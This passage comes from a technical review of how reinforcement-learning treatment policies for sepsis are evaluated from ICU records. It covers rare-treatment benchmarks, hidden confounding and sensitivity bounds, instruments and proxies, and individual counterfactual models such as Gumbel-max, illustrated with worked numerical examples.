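Under the default rule, random treatment does as well as the clinicians because the benchmark in effect replaces the random policy's worst choices with reasonable ones. A rare treatment behaves like a mixture of the common ones, so a policy that picks at random from all 25 treatments gets the same result as one that picks at random from those clinicians often used.

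The two extreme columns show how much of each policy's score comes from the data and how much from the rule for filling gaps. They are not realistic forecasts, since nobody thinks that 58% of the clinicians' patients would die. If one policy's lowest value is above another's highest, the ranking holds whatever effects rare treatments have. The best policy limited to common treatments passes this test against batch-constrained Q-learning, because its lowest value is 87.5% and the highest for batch-constrained Q-learning is 83.8%. No policy that Alif and colleagues examined passes it against the clinicians, whose highest value is 89.2%.

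They also compared policies from 20 learning methods. This test could rank only 6.6% of the pairs in which at least one policy used rare treatments. The share rises to 46.3% if we assume that rare treatments are no better than the average of the common ones. That assumption is plausible when doctors avoid a treatment because it is harmful, but less so when they avoid it out of habit. Half of the additional rankings would no longer hold if rare treatments had even 9% of the largest benefit the data allow.

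To check the approach, Alif and colleagues built similar benchmarks from a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew. None of 152,237 settled rankings was wrong when they used the exact effects of common treatments, but about one ranking in ten was wrong when they estimated those effects from a limited number of patients. The range between the extreme columns is therefore too narrow, because the estimates for common treatments are also uncertain.

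### Asking clinicians for the missing outcomes

One partial remedy is to ask clinicians what would probably have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. An analyst can add these judgements, known as *counterfactual annotations*, to the recorded outcomes.

In the earlier example, only three patients received a rare dose, and all three survived. Suppose doctors review the charts of 97 similar patients who received the usual dose, and judge that on average 80% of them would have survived on the rare one. Combining the two sources gives an estimated survival rate of (3 + 77.6)/100, or 80.6%, instead of the 100% estimated from the three patients alone. The rare dose now ranks below the usual dose, which has a survival rate of 90%. Doctors who read the free-text notes may also notice signs of severity that the state omits.

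The additional 97 results are opinions, and they may all be wrong in the same direction. If the doctors are 10 percentage points too optimistic, the combined estimate will be almost 10 points too high however many charts they review. An analyst can test for this by hiding some outcomes, asking the doctors to predict survival under the treatment each patient received, and comparing their predictions with the actual outcomes. But good predictions for familiar treatments don't guarantee good ones for unfamiliar treatments. Prediction is harder for a series of decisions, because the doctor has to imagine the rest of the stay under the target policy instead of ordinary care. Annotations are therefore most useful for ruling out policies that any experienced doctor would recognise as dangerous, and much less useful for questions on which experts disagree, such as when to add vasopressin.

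### Checking a reported value

Gottesman and colleagues suggest three questions for readers of such studies: whether the program had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the evaluation really used, and whether the policy would behave as intended in practice. More specific checks follow from the failures above:

- Look for the effective sample size, the average weight and the length of the stays that match the policy. A few dozen short stays can't support a claim about sepsis care in general.
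- See how random treatment and no treatment score under the same method. If they do well, a high score for the learned policy means little.
- Check that the researchers evaluated the policy on patients they had not used to learn it, and that they chose the estimator before seeing the results.
- Compare an estimate based on weights with one based on a model of future rewards. A large disagreement means that at least one is wrong.
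- Convert the value into deaths. If the policy would prevent nearly all of them, the estimate is almost certainly too high.
- Find out how often the policy recommends treatments that clinicians rarely gave in the same state, and whether its advantage survives if those treatments work badly.
- Ask whether clinicians reviewed individual recommendations, especially for patients whose doctors were withdrawing treatment.
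- List the reasons for treatment that the chart could have missed. None of the estimators corrects for them.

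## How much hidden confounding would overturn the answer

Intensive care charts leave out much of what clinicians act on. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that clinicians rely on what they see and what patients tell them, and that medical records rarely code either. Patients in emergency departments often have no earlier record at the hospital, so the data may not mention a condition such as undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay both the diagnosis of sepsis and the first antibiotics. Other common gaps in sepsis records are:

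- **How the patient looks.** Signs such as mottled skin may appear only in free-text notes, if at all.
- **The source of the infection.** An abscess in the abdomen and an infected bladder can produce the same lactate and blood pressure but have very different prospects.
- **When surgeons dealt with the source.** If they drained the abscess at noon, the patient may need less norepinephrine by evening whatever the ICU team does.
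- **What the patient and family want.** A family may decide against more aggressive treatment hours before anyone enters a formal order.

### Two explanations for the same records

In the earlier example of vasopressin and lactate, the same records were consistent with a mortality under "never treat" of 24% if there is no hidden confounding and 21% if the drug does nothing. The 21% figure arises if 150 of the 400 patients with high lactate would die with or without the drug, and doctors treated 105 of those 150 (70%) and 195 of the other 250 (78%). The other 45 of the 150 went untreated, and they are the 45 deaths recorded among the 100 untreated patients.

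da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formulas. For a hidden factor u, the average reward in the records and the average reward if everyone in state s received treatment a are

- in the records: Σ E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s, a)
- if everyone received a: Σ E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s).

Here u is whether the patient was dying anyway. Dying patients made up 45% of the untreated group but only 37.5% of all patients with high lactate, so mortality in the untreated group overstates the mortality expected under a "never treat" policy.

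No test on the records can rule out hidden confounding. Namkoong and colleagues note that a factor that accounts for all the confounding always exists mathematically, because we can define it as the patient's full set of unseen potential outcomes. Analysts therefore use a form of *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong the hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

### The E-value

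The *E-value* is the simplest such calculation. It is the smallest association, expressed as a risk ratio, that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result, over and above everything the analyst adjusted for. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

OVISS, the study of when to start vasopressin, reports an adjusted odds ratio for death of 0.81, with an upper confidence limit of 0.91. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* uses the square root of the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio when at least 15% of patients have the outcome, and inverts a risk ratio below 1 before applying the formula.

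| | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Square root | 0.90 | 0.954 |
| Inverse | 1.11 | 1.048 |
| E-value | 1.46 | 1.27 |

An analyst who skipped the square root would get 1.77 for the estimate, which makes the result look sturdier than it is.

A hidden factor that raises the risk of death 1.46 times, and is 1.46 times as common among patients who started vasopressin late, could account for the whole estimate. In general, a factor that multiplies the risk of death by D and is T times as common in one group as in the other can change the risk ratio by a factor of at most D × T / (D + T − 1). For example, if mottled skin doubles the risk of death, it needs to be only 1.25 times as common among late starters to explain the estimate, and 1.10 times as common to move the confidence limit to 1. The limit matters more in practice, because once it reaches 1 the data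 are compatible with no benefit.

These are minimum strengths, and they apply only when the sign is very common. A ratio of 1.25 is enough if all late starters and 80% of early starters have mottled skin. If only 20% of early starters have it, 33% of late starters would need to, a ratio of 1.67. That is still quite possible for a sign that doctors act on. The E-value also doesn't show the direction of the bias. Doctors may start vasopressin early in the patients who look worst, in which case the true benefit would be larger than the estimate.

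The E-value also depends only on the risk ratio or its confidence limit, so a study that adjusted for five variables and one that adjusted for fifty get the same E-value if they report the same ratio. It applies to a single comparison of treatments, while a policy may involve fifteen decisions. It ignores errors other than confounding. In the earlier example of immortal time bias, a useless drug appeared to lower mortality from 34.5% to 20%. That result has an E-value of 2.85, nearly twice the figure for OVISS.

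The stroke registry study adds an objection specific to reinforcement learning. Its apparent gain had an E-value of 18.37 but disappeared when the reward was adjusted for baseline severity. Rhee explains that the E-value covers hidden factors that affect treatment and outcome, but not severity built into the reward. The E-value was also inflated, because Rhee obtained the risk ratio by taking the exponential of the gain divided by its standard error, a conversion he calls non-standard. This gives a risk ratio of about 9.4 for a gain of 0.06 points on the Rankin scale. The ratio depends more on the precision of the estimate than on its size, so a bigger registry would produce a higher E-value for the same gain.

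### Bounds on the value of a policy

A more general approach limits how much the hidden factor could have influenced doctors' decisions, then finds the lowest and highest policy values compatible with that limit and the records. The usual version is the *marginal sensitivity model*. Let b(a | s) be the probability of treatment a for patients with charted state s, and b(a | s, u) the probability when we also know u. The model assumes that

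1/Λ ≤ [b(a | s, u) / (1 − b(a | s, u))] / [b(a | s) / (1 − b(a | s))] ≤ Λ.

Λ (lambda) is the most that the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by, so Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In the version of the lactate example where the drug does nothing, the odds of treatment are 3 (300 to 100) for all patients with high lactate and 2.33 (105 to 45) for those who are dying. The odds for dying patients are lower by a factor of 1.29, so a Λ of only 1.29 is enough to allow for this hidden factor.

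To see where the bounds come from, take Λ = 2 and the policy "never treat". Each of the 100 untreated patients with high lactate normally has a weight of 4, because one in four such patients went untreated. With Λ = 2 the weight can be anything from 2.5 to 7, but the weights must still add up to 400. The worst case gives the 55 survivors a weight of 2.5 each, or 137.5 in total, and leaves 262.5 for the patients who died. The best case gives the 45 who died 2.5 each, or 112.5. Adding the 60 deaths among patients with low lactate, mortality under "never treat" is between 17.3% and 32.3%. The same calculation for both policies gives:

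| Λ | Mortality, "treat if high" | Mortality, "never treat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 1.29 | 19.2% to 21.0% | 21.0% to 27.7% |
| 2 | 18.3% to 23.3% | 17.3% to 32.3% |

Treatment looks better for any Λ below 1.29. Above that, the two policies' ranges overlap, and we can't tell from the records which is better without a further assumption. These ranges don't include sampling error, so data from more patients would not narrow them.

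Researchers can't estimate Λ from the data. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, suggest comparing the hidden factor with charted ones. The analyst removes one measurement at a time from the model of doctors' behaviour and records how much the odds of treatment change. In their MIMIC-III sepsis data, 90% of these changes corresponded to a Λ of 1.42 or less, and 99% to 2.48 or less. An analyst who believes that no hidden factor matters more than the charted ones could choose a value in that range. But a doctor's impression that a patient is dying could easily influence treatment more than any single blood test. Removing one measurement can also have little effect because others carry the same information.

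### Why bounds widen with every decision

Small biases compound when the same hidden factor affects many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which treatment has no effect. Half the patients will do well and half badly, whatever anyone does, and doctors are slightly more likely to treat those who will do well. Namkoong and colleagues use a parameter Γ (gamma), which limits the ratio of the odds of treatment between any two patients with the same chart. (In the lactate example, Γ is 1.52 where Λ is 1.29.)

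Suppose Γ is 1.2, so that doctors treat 52% of the patients who will do well and 48% of the others at each step. This is how "always treat" and "never treat" would appear in unlimited data:

| Decisions | Good outcomes, "always treat" | Good outcomes, "never treat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 61% | 39% |
| 15 | 80% | 20% |

The true figure is 50% in every cell. After fifteen decisions, bounds that allow for such a factor must include both 50% and 80%, even though each decision the doctors make is almost indistinguishable from a coin toss.

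Namkoong and colleagues therefore study a milder case, in which hidden confounding affects only one decision, at a known step. Their example is whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. They assume the care team then follows standard protocols based on charted measurements. They tested the method in a sepsis simulator with diabetes status, four vital signs and three treatments that can be on or off. Each stay lasted at most five steps. Two of the policies they compared differed only in whether to give antibiotics at the first step.

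With a true Γ of 2, ordinary evaluation exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. The new bounds still ranked the policies correctly, because the lowest possible value with antibiotics was above the highest possible value without them. In a second test, with a true Γ of 5, the ranking held until the analyst allowed for a Γ of 5.6. On the same data, a cruder bound, which doesn't require the weights to add up correctly, could no longer rank the policies once the allowed Γ reached 1.75.

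These results come from a simulator in which antibiotics help, and they don't show how robust any estimate from real ICU records is. The assumption of a single confounded decision is plausible for the first antibiotic, but much less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust all day based on how the patient looks. Namkoong and colleagues say that allowing for even two to five confounded decisions would need new methods. They also found that beyond about ten steps, too few patients match the target policy for reliable estimates.

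Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid multiplying weights over a long series of decisions. They compare how often patients would be in each state under the target policy with how often they were under the behaviour policy. These frequencies must be consistent with one another, because patients who enter one state must have come from another, and this rules out many of the extreme cases that a product of weights would allow. The resulting bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value inside them is compatible with the data and assumptions. In a two-state example, the bounds contained the true value of 1.5 in every version Kallus and Zhou tried once they allowed the odds of treatment to vary by a factor of 3.

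The method is not ready for ICU data. It needs a small number of states, and it estimates a long-run average reward, whereas an ICU stay ends in discharge or death. It also assumes *memoryless* confounding, in which past treatment does not influence the hidden factor. Kallus and Zhou apply this assumption to fixed traits such as socioeconomic status. Bruns-Smith and Zhou count such a trait as memoryless only if the charted state already contains good substitutes for it. The stricter view seems right for intensive care, since the worst case in the table above comes from a fixed trait.

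Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every step and build a bound on its strength, Λ, into fitted Q-iteration. They replace the average future reward after a treatment with a weighted mix of that average and the average of the worst outcomes, defined as the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) of the distribution (the worst third when Λ is 2). The average of the worst outcomes gets a weight of (1 − b)(1 − 1/Λ), where b is the probability that doctors give the treatment, so the method is more cautious about treatments that doctors rarely give. Bruns-Smith and Zhou also found that, in a simple linear model, the bias grows in proportion to the number of steps when the effects of a change fade over time, but can grow exponentially when those effects build up.

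The data allow a partial check for hidden confounding. If a hidden factor persists from step to step, older measurements should usually help predict the next state even when the analyst knows the current one. In the MIMIC-III data, adding one earlier time step improved predictions at 13 of 17 steps, and adding a second did so at 8 of 16, so the analysis included both. But this check would miss a hidden factor that arises afresh at each step, such as a moment of visible distress.

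When Bruns-Smith and Zhou increased Λ from 1 to 2.5, the learned policy recommended fluids alone less often and vasopressors more often, so the recommendation depends on Λ, which nobody can measure. They say the shift agrees with clinical studies that warn against excess fluid, but they do not present it as a medical analysis.

### Negative controls, instruments and proxies

Additional data can sometimes reveal or correct hidden confounding, but each method replaces the original assumption with another that the records can't confirm.

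A *negative control* is a comparison in which the treatment should have no effect. Vasopressin given today can't influence whether a patient had a fall last month. If patients who started vasopressin early had fewer falls, even after adjustment, they were probably less frail to begin with. Researchers can also replace the treatment instead of the outcome. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* tests whether shingles vaccination is associated with a lower risk of dementia, then repeats the analysis with influenza vaccination. A similar association for both vaccines could mean that people who accept vaccines are healthier in general. The new assumption is that the control shares the hidden causes of the original comparison and that the treatment has no effect on it. Finding no difference in past falls, for example, wouldn't show whether the timing of abscess drainage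 confounds the original comparison.

An *instrumental variable* changes which treatment patients receive but has no other connection with the outcome. The habits of the doctor on duty are a common candidate. Suppose chance decides which doctor a patient gets. One group of doctors starts vasopressin early in 60% of patients and another in 40%, and their patients' mortality is 28% and 30%. A difference of 20 percentage points in treatment goes with a difference of 2 points in mortality, so early treatment appears to lower mortality by 2/0.2 = 10 points among patients whose treatment depends on the doctor. (This also requires that no patient would get early treatment only from the more reluctant group.)

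The calculation assumes that the doctors differ in no other way that affects survival. This assumption is called the *exclusion restriction*. If the first group also gives antibiotics sooner, and this alone saves one patient in a hundred, the true effect is 5 points instead of 10, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies any such error by five. Rhee tried an instrument in the stroke registry and rejected the result because the instrument violated this restriction.

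A credible instrument can also help to choose Λ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) does this with a job training study that randomised eligibility. The paper chooses the smallest Λ at which the lower bound from the sensitivity model is no higher than the one from the instrument.

*Proxies* are charted variables that reflect the hidden factor imperfectly. Suppose frailty is uncharted, but the records show who lived in a nursing home and who used a walking frame. Among untreated patients from nursing homes, 68% used a frame and 42% died. Among other untreated patients, 32% used a frame and 18% died. The analyst looks for a number f for patients with a frame and n for those without, so that

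- 0.68f + 0.32n = 0.42
- 0.32f + 0.68n = 0.18.

The solution is f = 0.633 and n = −0.033. If half of all patients, treated and untreated, used a frame, the estimated mortality with no treatment is 0.5 × 0.633 − 0.5 × 0.033 = 30%. If a third of the untreated patients came from nursing homes, the observed mortality among all untreated patients was only 26%, because most of the patients doctors had left untreated were robust.

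For this to work, living in a nursing home must be related to death only through frailty, and using a frame must be related to treatment and to living in a nursing home only through frailty. The proxies must also distinguish all the relevant levels of the hidden factor, a condition called *completeness*. Two yes-or-no proxies can't separate three levels of frailty, or frailty from a family's wishes. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe completeness as unverifiable. Kallus and Zhou object that one such method, which uses past and future states as negative controls, in effect requires a proxy for every hidden confounder.

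### Information that is missing at the bedside

Sometimes the database contains the confounder but the bedside tool can't use it. A doctor's note may not be available in time, or a hospital may forbid a program from using socioeconomic information. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*. Deleting such variables from the records before training, because the tool won't have them, creates hidden confounding that the analyst could have avoided by keeping them.

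In the first example, with 200 patients, leaving out severity made a beneficial treatment look harmful. The analyst can avoid this mistake by including severity in the evaluation, even if the tool doesn't have access to it. Kim and colleagues apply the same principle when they weight each decision by π(a | x) / b(a | x, u), where π is the policy, b is the model of doctors' behaviour, x is the information available to the tool, and u is the information available only in the database.

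Kim and colleagues also estimate how much a policy loses by not having u. In the 200-patient example the loss is zero, because treatment helps both severe and mild patients. In the earlier example about fluids, a tool that knew how much fluid each patient had already received could lower mortality from 30% to 25%. A hospital could compare that five-point reduction with the cost of making the information available. Kim and colleagues provide a significance test for the loss, but it can fail when the policies with and without u are identical. They support the method with simulations. The method assumes that the database contains every confounder.

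### Moving a policy to another hospital

A policy learned in one hospital may also fail in another because the patients differ. If treatment works equally well in both places, reweighting for the new hospital's mix of patients is enough. At a hospital where 80% of patients are severe, the death rates in the first example would give 33% mortality for "treat everyone" and 42% for "treat no one".

Hidden confounding makes this harder, because the death rates from the first hospital may be wrong. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine data from several sources that may each supply part of the answer; for example, one hospital might have a usable instrument and another might record good proxies. The analyst draws a diagram of causes and effects and marks which parts differ between hospitals. If the diagram shows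 the data are sufficient, the method estimates the rewards and transitions for the new hospital and chooses a policy that does well under the least favourable estimates compatible with the data.

Liao and colleagues prove limits on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one, and support the method with numerical experiments. The guarantees depend on the diagram being right, on completeness for the proxies, and on enough data about the treatments a good policy would use. If surgeons at the new hospital drain abscesses sooner and the diagram omits this difference, the method can carry over the wrong death rates, and no one could detect the error from the first hospital's records.

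## What would have happened to one particular patient

The estimates so far are averages over all patients or over patients of one type. But when a patient dies, her family or a court may want to know whether she herself would have lived under different care. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) points out that a malpractice claim can succeed only if there is evidence that proper care would have prevented the injury.

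### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose a very large trial with no flaws finds 20% mortality with a treatment and 30% without it. One patient received the treatment and died. Would she have lived without it?

Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with treatment and one without, which makes four kinds of patient. Here are two ways to divide 100 patients among them:

| With treatment | Without treatment | If treatment harms nobody | If treatment kills 20 |
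|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Dies | 20 | 0 |
| Lives | Dies | 10 | 30 |
| Dies | Lives | 0 | 20 |
| Lives | Lives | 70 | 50 |

Both columns match the trial, with 20 deaths if everyone is treated and 30 if no one is. If treatment harms nobody, all 20 patients who died with it would also have died without it. If it kills 20 patients, all 20 would have lived without it. Cases in between are possible, so the share of these patients who would have lived without treatment can be anything from 0 to 100%.

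Enrolling more patients would not narrow this range, because a larger trial would only confirm the 20% and 30%. Recording more about the patients would give separate death rates for, say, older and younger people, but each group would then have its own range. A group's range narrows to a single value only if all its patients would have the same outcome under one of the two options.

We can learn a little more from the trial about untreated patients who died. Treatment would have saved 10 of these 30 patients in one column and all 30 in the other, so their chance of surviving with treatment was at least a third.

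An analyst can get a single answer by assuming that treatment never harms anyone, a form of *monotonicity*. Only the harmless column then remains, and the share of treated deaths that treatment caused is 0. A trial could contradict this assumption by showing that some type of patient dies more often with treatment, but no trial can confirm it. The assumption is hard to believe for vasopressors, since a drug that saves many patients by raising their blood pressure may kill a few by reducing the blood supply to the gut.

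### Structural causal models

To answer questions about individuals, researchers use a *structural causal model*. It consists of fixed rules that compute each variable from its direct causes and a hidden noise term. In a Markov decision process, the rule for the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ),

where uₜ is the noise. Once we know the noise, nothing about the next state is left to chance. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, call the noise a "scenario", meaning everything relevant that the decision-maker can't influence.

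Counterfactual inference then takes three steps, which Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi (2020), in *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings*, call abduction, intervention and estimation:

1. Infer the noise from what happened to the patient.
2. Change the action and keep the noise.
3. Recompute the outcome.

Suppose each patient in the trial has a noise value u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In both a no-harm model and a harm model, a patient would die with treatment if u is below 0.2. Without treatment, the patient would die if u is below 0.3 in the no-harm model, or if u is above 0.7 in the harm model. Both models give 20% mortality with treatment and 30% without it.

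The patient died with treatment, so her u is below 0.2 in either model. Without treatment, she would still have died in the no-harm model, because her u is also below 0.3, but she would have lived in the harm model, because her u is not above 0.7.

Checking the averages doesn't help to choose between the models. For 100 treated patients, the no-harm model predicts that without treatment the 20 who died would still have died, along with 10 of the survivors. The harm model predicts that those 20 would have lived and 30 of the survivors would have died, so both models predict 30 deaths. Buesing and colleagues prove more generally that if a model describes the data correctly, its counterfactual results, averaged over patients, equal the average result of the new policy. A model can therefore predict every average correctly even if its predictions are wrong for all the patients who died.

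### The Gumbel-max model

The no-harm assumption covers only two outcomes, while a model of intensive care may have hundreds of possible next states. Oberst and Sontag's *Gumbel-max* model handles any number. Each possible next state j gets the score

log pⱼ + gⱼ,

where pⱼ is its probability and gⱼ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest score occurs, and this reproduces the probabilities exactly. To find out what another action would have led to, the analyst keeps the random numbers consistent with what happened and puts in the probabilities for the new action.

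In the trial, the patient died with treatment, so log 0.2 + g(death) was greater than log 0.8 + g(survival). This means g(death) exceeded g(survival) by more than log 4, or 1.39. Without treatment, a gap of more than log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, would be enough for her to die, so under the model she would also have died untreated. The no-harm assumption gives the same answer.

The two agree because the Gumbel-max model satisfies *counterfactual stability*. This means that if state i occurred, another action could have led to a different state j only if that action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. Withholding treatment multiplies the probability of death by 1.5 and that of survival by 0.875, so a patient who died with treatment would also have died without it. Oberst and Sontag prove that, with two treatments and two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

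One of their examples supports assuming stability. In it, another action leaves the observed state as likely as before and makes a second state less likely. Without the stability condition, a model that fits the data perfectly can still move the patient to that second state. But stability is a modelling choice, and they acknowledge that data can't distinguish the Gumbel-max model from any other that reproduces the same probabilities. If the treatment in fact saves 15 patients in every 100 and kills 5, mortality in the trial is still 20% with treatment and 30% without. A quarter of the treated patients who died would then have lived without treatment, but the Gumbel-max estimate of that share would still be 0.

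The Gumbel-max model can also produce odd results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes a case with three possible next states, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The second state occurred. From a different starting state, the probabilities would have been 40%, 0% and 60%. The model raises the third state's probability from 60% to 65%, although that state could have occurred in reality and did not.

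### A flawed policy in a sepsis simulator

Oberst and Sontag mainly wanted to find faults in learned policies. They used a simulator of sepsis with four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation). One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. Patients go home (reward 1) once all four signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and die (reward −1) if three signs are abnormal at once.

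The simulated doctors saw every variable and followed the best policy, except that they changed treatment at random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag drew 1,000 stays of up to 20 steps, removed glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a policy from the remaining data. When they ran this policy on new simulated patients, it did worse than the doctors. Two standard off-policy methods, weighted importance sampling and simulation in the learned model, had both scored it higher than the doctors.

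The average over counterfactual trajectories was just as optimistic, and the fault was visible only in individual cases. For each patient, Oberst and Sontag drew five trajectories under the learned policy and compared the most common ending with the real one. In 10% of the stays, the patient had died but the model predicted discharge. In one of these, glucose was dangerously low at several steps where the learned policy would have stopped all treatment, yet all five counterfactual trajectories ended in a quick discharge. The model had no glucose variable, and because diabetes is uncommon, patients in its data whose other three signs were normal usually went home when treatment stopped.

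These counterfactual trajectories helped because anyone who could see the glucose readings would notice that they were wrong. The same kind of review can work on real patients if the chart or notes contain what the model lacks. For example, Ji and colleagues found the heart surgery patient in the rebuilt AI Clinician by reading clinical notes. This kind of review can't expose a fault that depends on a sign nobody wrote down.

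### Hindsight on real sepsis records

*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) applies the three steps to 15,992 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. In its model, each new measurement is an expected value plus a spread multiplied by the noise. The expected value and the spread both depend on the current state and treatment, so the analyst can solve for the noise exactly. For example, if the expected SOFA score is 8 with a spread of 2, and the patient's score is 10, the noise is +1. If a different dose gives an expected score of 6 with a spread of 1, the same noise gives a counterfactual score of 7.

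For each patient, they searched for the changes to at most three treatment steps that would have lowered the total SOFA score the most. The median reduction was 5%. They take this to mean that clinicians' choices were close to optimal for most patients, even with hindsight. For 176 patients the reduction was at least 15%, and they suggest that experts review such cases. In one of these cases, the best changes under the model were to give more fluid early on and to replace some of the later fluid with vasopressors.

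Using the model to select cases for review is reasonable, but the percentages are much less reliable. A stay of 12 steps allows more than three million such sequences, and a search for the best one tends to pick a sequence whose benefit the model overestimates, so the 5% is more likely to be too high than too low. Hidden confounding, which Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume is absent, could bias it in either direction. The formula also implies that a patient who did worse than expected on one dose would have done worse than expected on every dose. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that all models of this type that fit the data equally well give the same counterfactual answers, but a different type of model could fit just as well and give different answers.

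### How a patient's own record loses its influence

A counterfactual prediction is meant to be specific to one patient, but in the Gumbel-max model it can stop being specific after a few steps. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows when this happens. Suppose a patient was in shock, and her possible next states were continued shock or death. In the counterfactual, she has already left the ICU, and her possible next states are the ward or home. The two lists share no states, so what happened to her in shock gives no information about the random numbers for the ward and home. From then on, the model's prediction for her is the average for any patient in that state.

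Kazemi and colleagues restrict the search to policies under which the real record can influence the counterfactual path again within k steps. In ten-step stays from the sepsis simulator, a patient who was neither dead nor discharged at the end could get the best achievable result with k = 3. For a stay that ended in catastrophe, improving on the real outcome required a much looser limit. This is awkward because people most want to ask about deaths, and preventing a death usually requires a path far from the real one.

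All these models also draw fresh noise at every step, independent of earlier noise, so they can't represent a lasting trait such as frailty unless the state includes it. If a patient's death on the tenth day suggests that she was frail all along, the model can't use that information when it recomputes the first day.

### Bounds in place of a single answer

Lally and colleagues' 2025 method gives the lowest and highest probability over many causal models instead of picking one. They found formulas for these bounds, which avoids a search that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. To narrow the range, they assume counterfactual stability and a second condition, *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under the second condition, an outcome that occurred can't become less likely under another action than it is for patients in general, and one that could have occurred but didn't can't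 become more likely. Applied to the trial, the formulas give:

| Patient | Question | No extra assumptions | Both assumptions | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, died | Chance of living without treatment | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Untreated, died | Chance of living with treatment | 33% to 100% | 33% to 80% | 33% |

The 80% limit is the survival rate of all treated patients. Using it assumes that someone who died would not have had a better chance than average. That seems sensible, but the trial also fits the column in the earlier table where treatment kills 20 and every patient who died untreated would have lived with treatment. In the first row of this table, the assumptions alone determine the answer. Lally and colleagues let users drop either assumption, which widens the bounds.

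In October 2026, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extended the method to probabilities estimated from limited data. Each probability gets a confidence interval, and the bounds cover every value in the intervals as well as every causal model that meets the two assumptions. They tested it on a navigation task in which the true value of a policy was 333:

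| Data used | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

With a million paths, nearly all of the remaining width comes from not knowing the causal model, and more data would not remove it.

The new method also finds the smallest number of changed decisions that would have guaranteed a chosen average result, even under the least favourable model within the bounds. In one simulated sepsis stay that ended badly, deaths along the counterfactual paths fell as the method allowed more changes. In several other simulated tasks, fewer changes often appeared to be enough under the Gumbel-max model. Lally and colleagues could not make this comparison for sepsis because the Gumbel-max calculation took too long. All the tests used simulated environments. The method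 also assumes no hidden confounding, and they leave dealing with it to future work.

### Models that predict outcomes for similar patients

Another group of models often carries the label "counterfactual" but answers a different question. They take a patient's history and a planned series of treatments, and predict what will follow. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation*, define the target as

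E[Yᵍ | H = h],

the average potential outcome under policy g for patients with history h at the time of the decision. Nothing that happened afterwards enters the calculation. In the trial, such a model would predict 30% mortality without treatment for the patient who died, just as it would for everyone else. A doctor choosing a treatment needs this kind of prediction, but it doesn't answer the family's question.

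The best-known models differ mainly in how they deal with confounding:

- The *Counterfactual Recurrent Network* compresses the history with a recurrent network. Training discourages the summary from predicting the next treatment, so that treated and untreated patients look more alike.
- The *Causal Transformer* pursues the same aim with three transformer networks, which *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes as separate encoders for measurements, past treatments and past outcomes.
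- *G-Net* applies the g-formula, with a recurrent network as the model of how patients develop.

Among the successors, *DeepBlip* (2025) estimates the difference between treatments over time. *CAETC* (2026) changes how the planned treatment enters the network, because the network can give the treatment too little weight when the summary of the history is long.

Chen and colleagues trained their model on artificial datasets, for which a simulation supplies the correct answers. The user then gives the model patient records and the treatments the new policy would have chosen for those patients, and it makes predictions without further training. Its average error was the lowest in six of seven tests, all of which used wholly or partly simulated data. In a simulated cancer test, its error was 0.19 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.22 for the Causal Transformer, 0.33 for the Counterfactual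 Recurrent Network and 0.66 for G-Net.

*Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) also presents a pretrained model, but it predicts one step at a time and feeds the average prediction back in as if it had occurred. Chen and colleagues object that this doesn't generally give the right average. Suppose a patient's lactate is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and the risk of death is 10% at 2, 15% at 4 and 40% at 6. The true risk is 25%, but a model that uses the average lactate of 4 will predict 15%.

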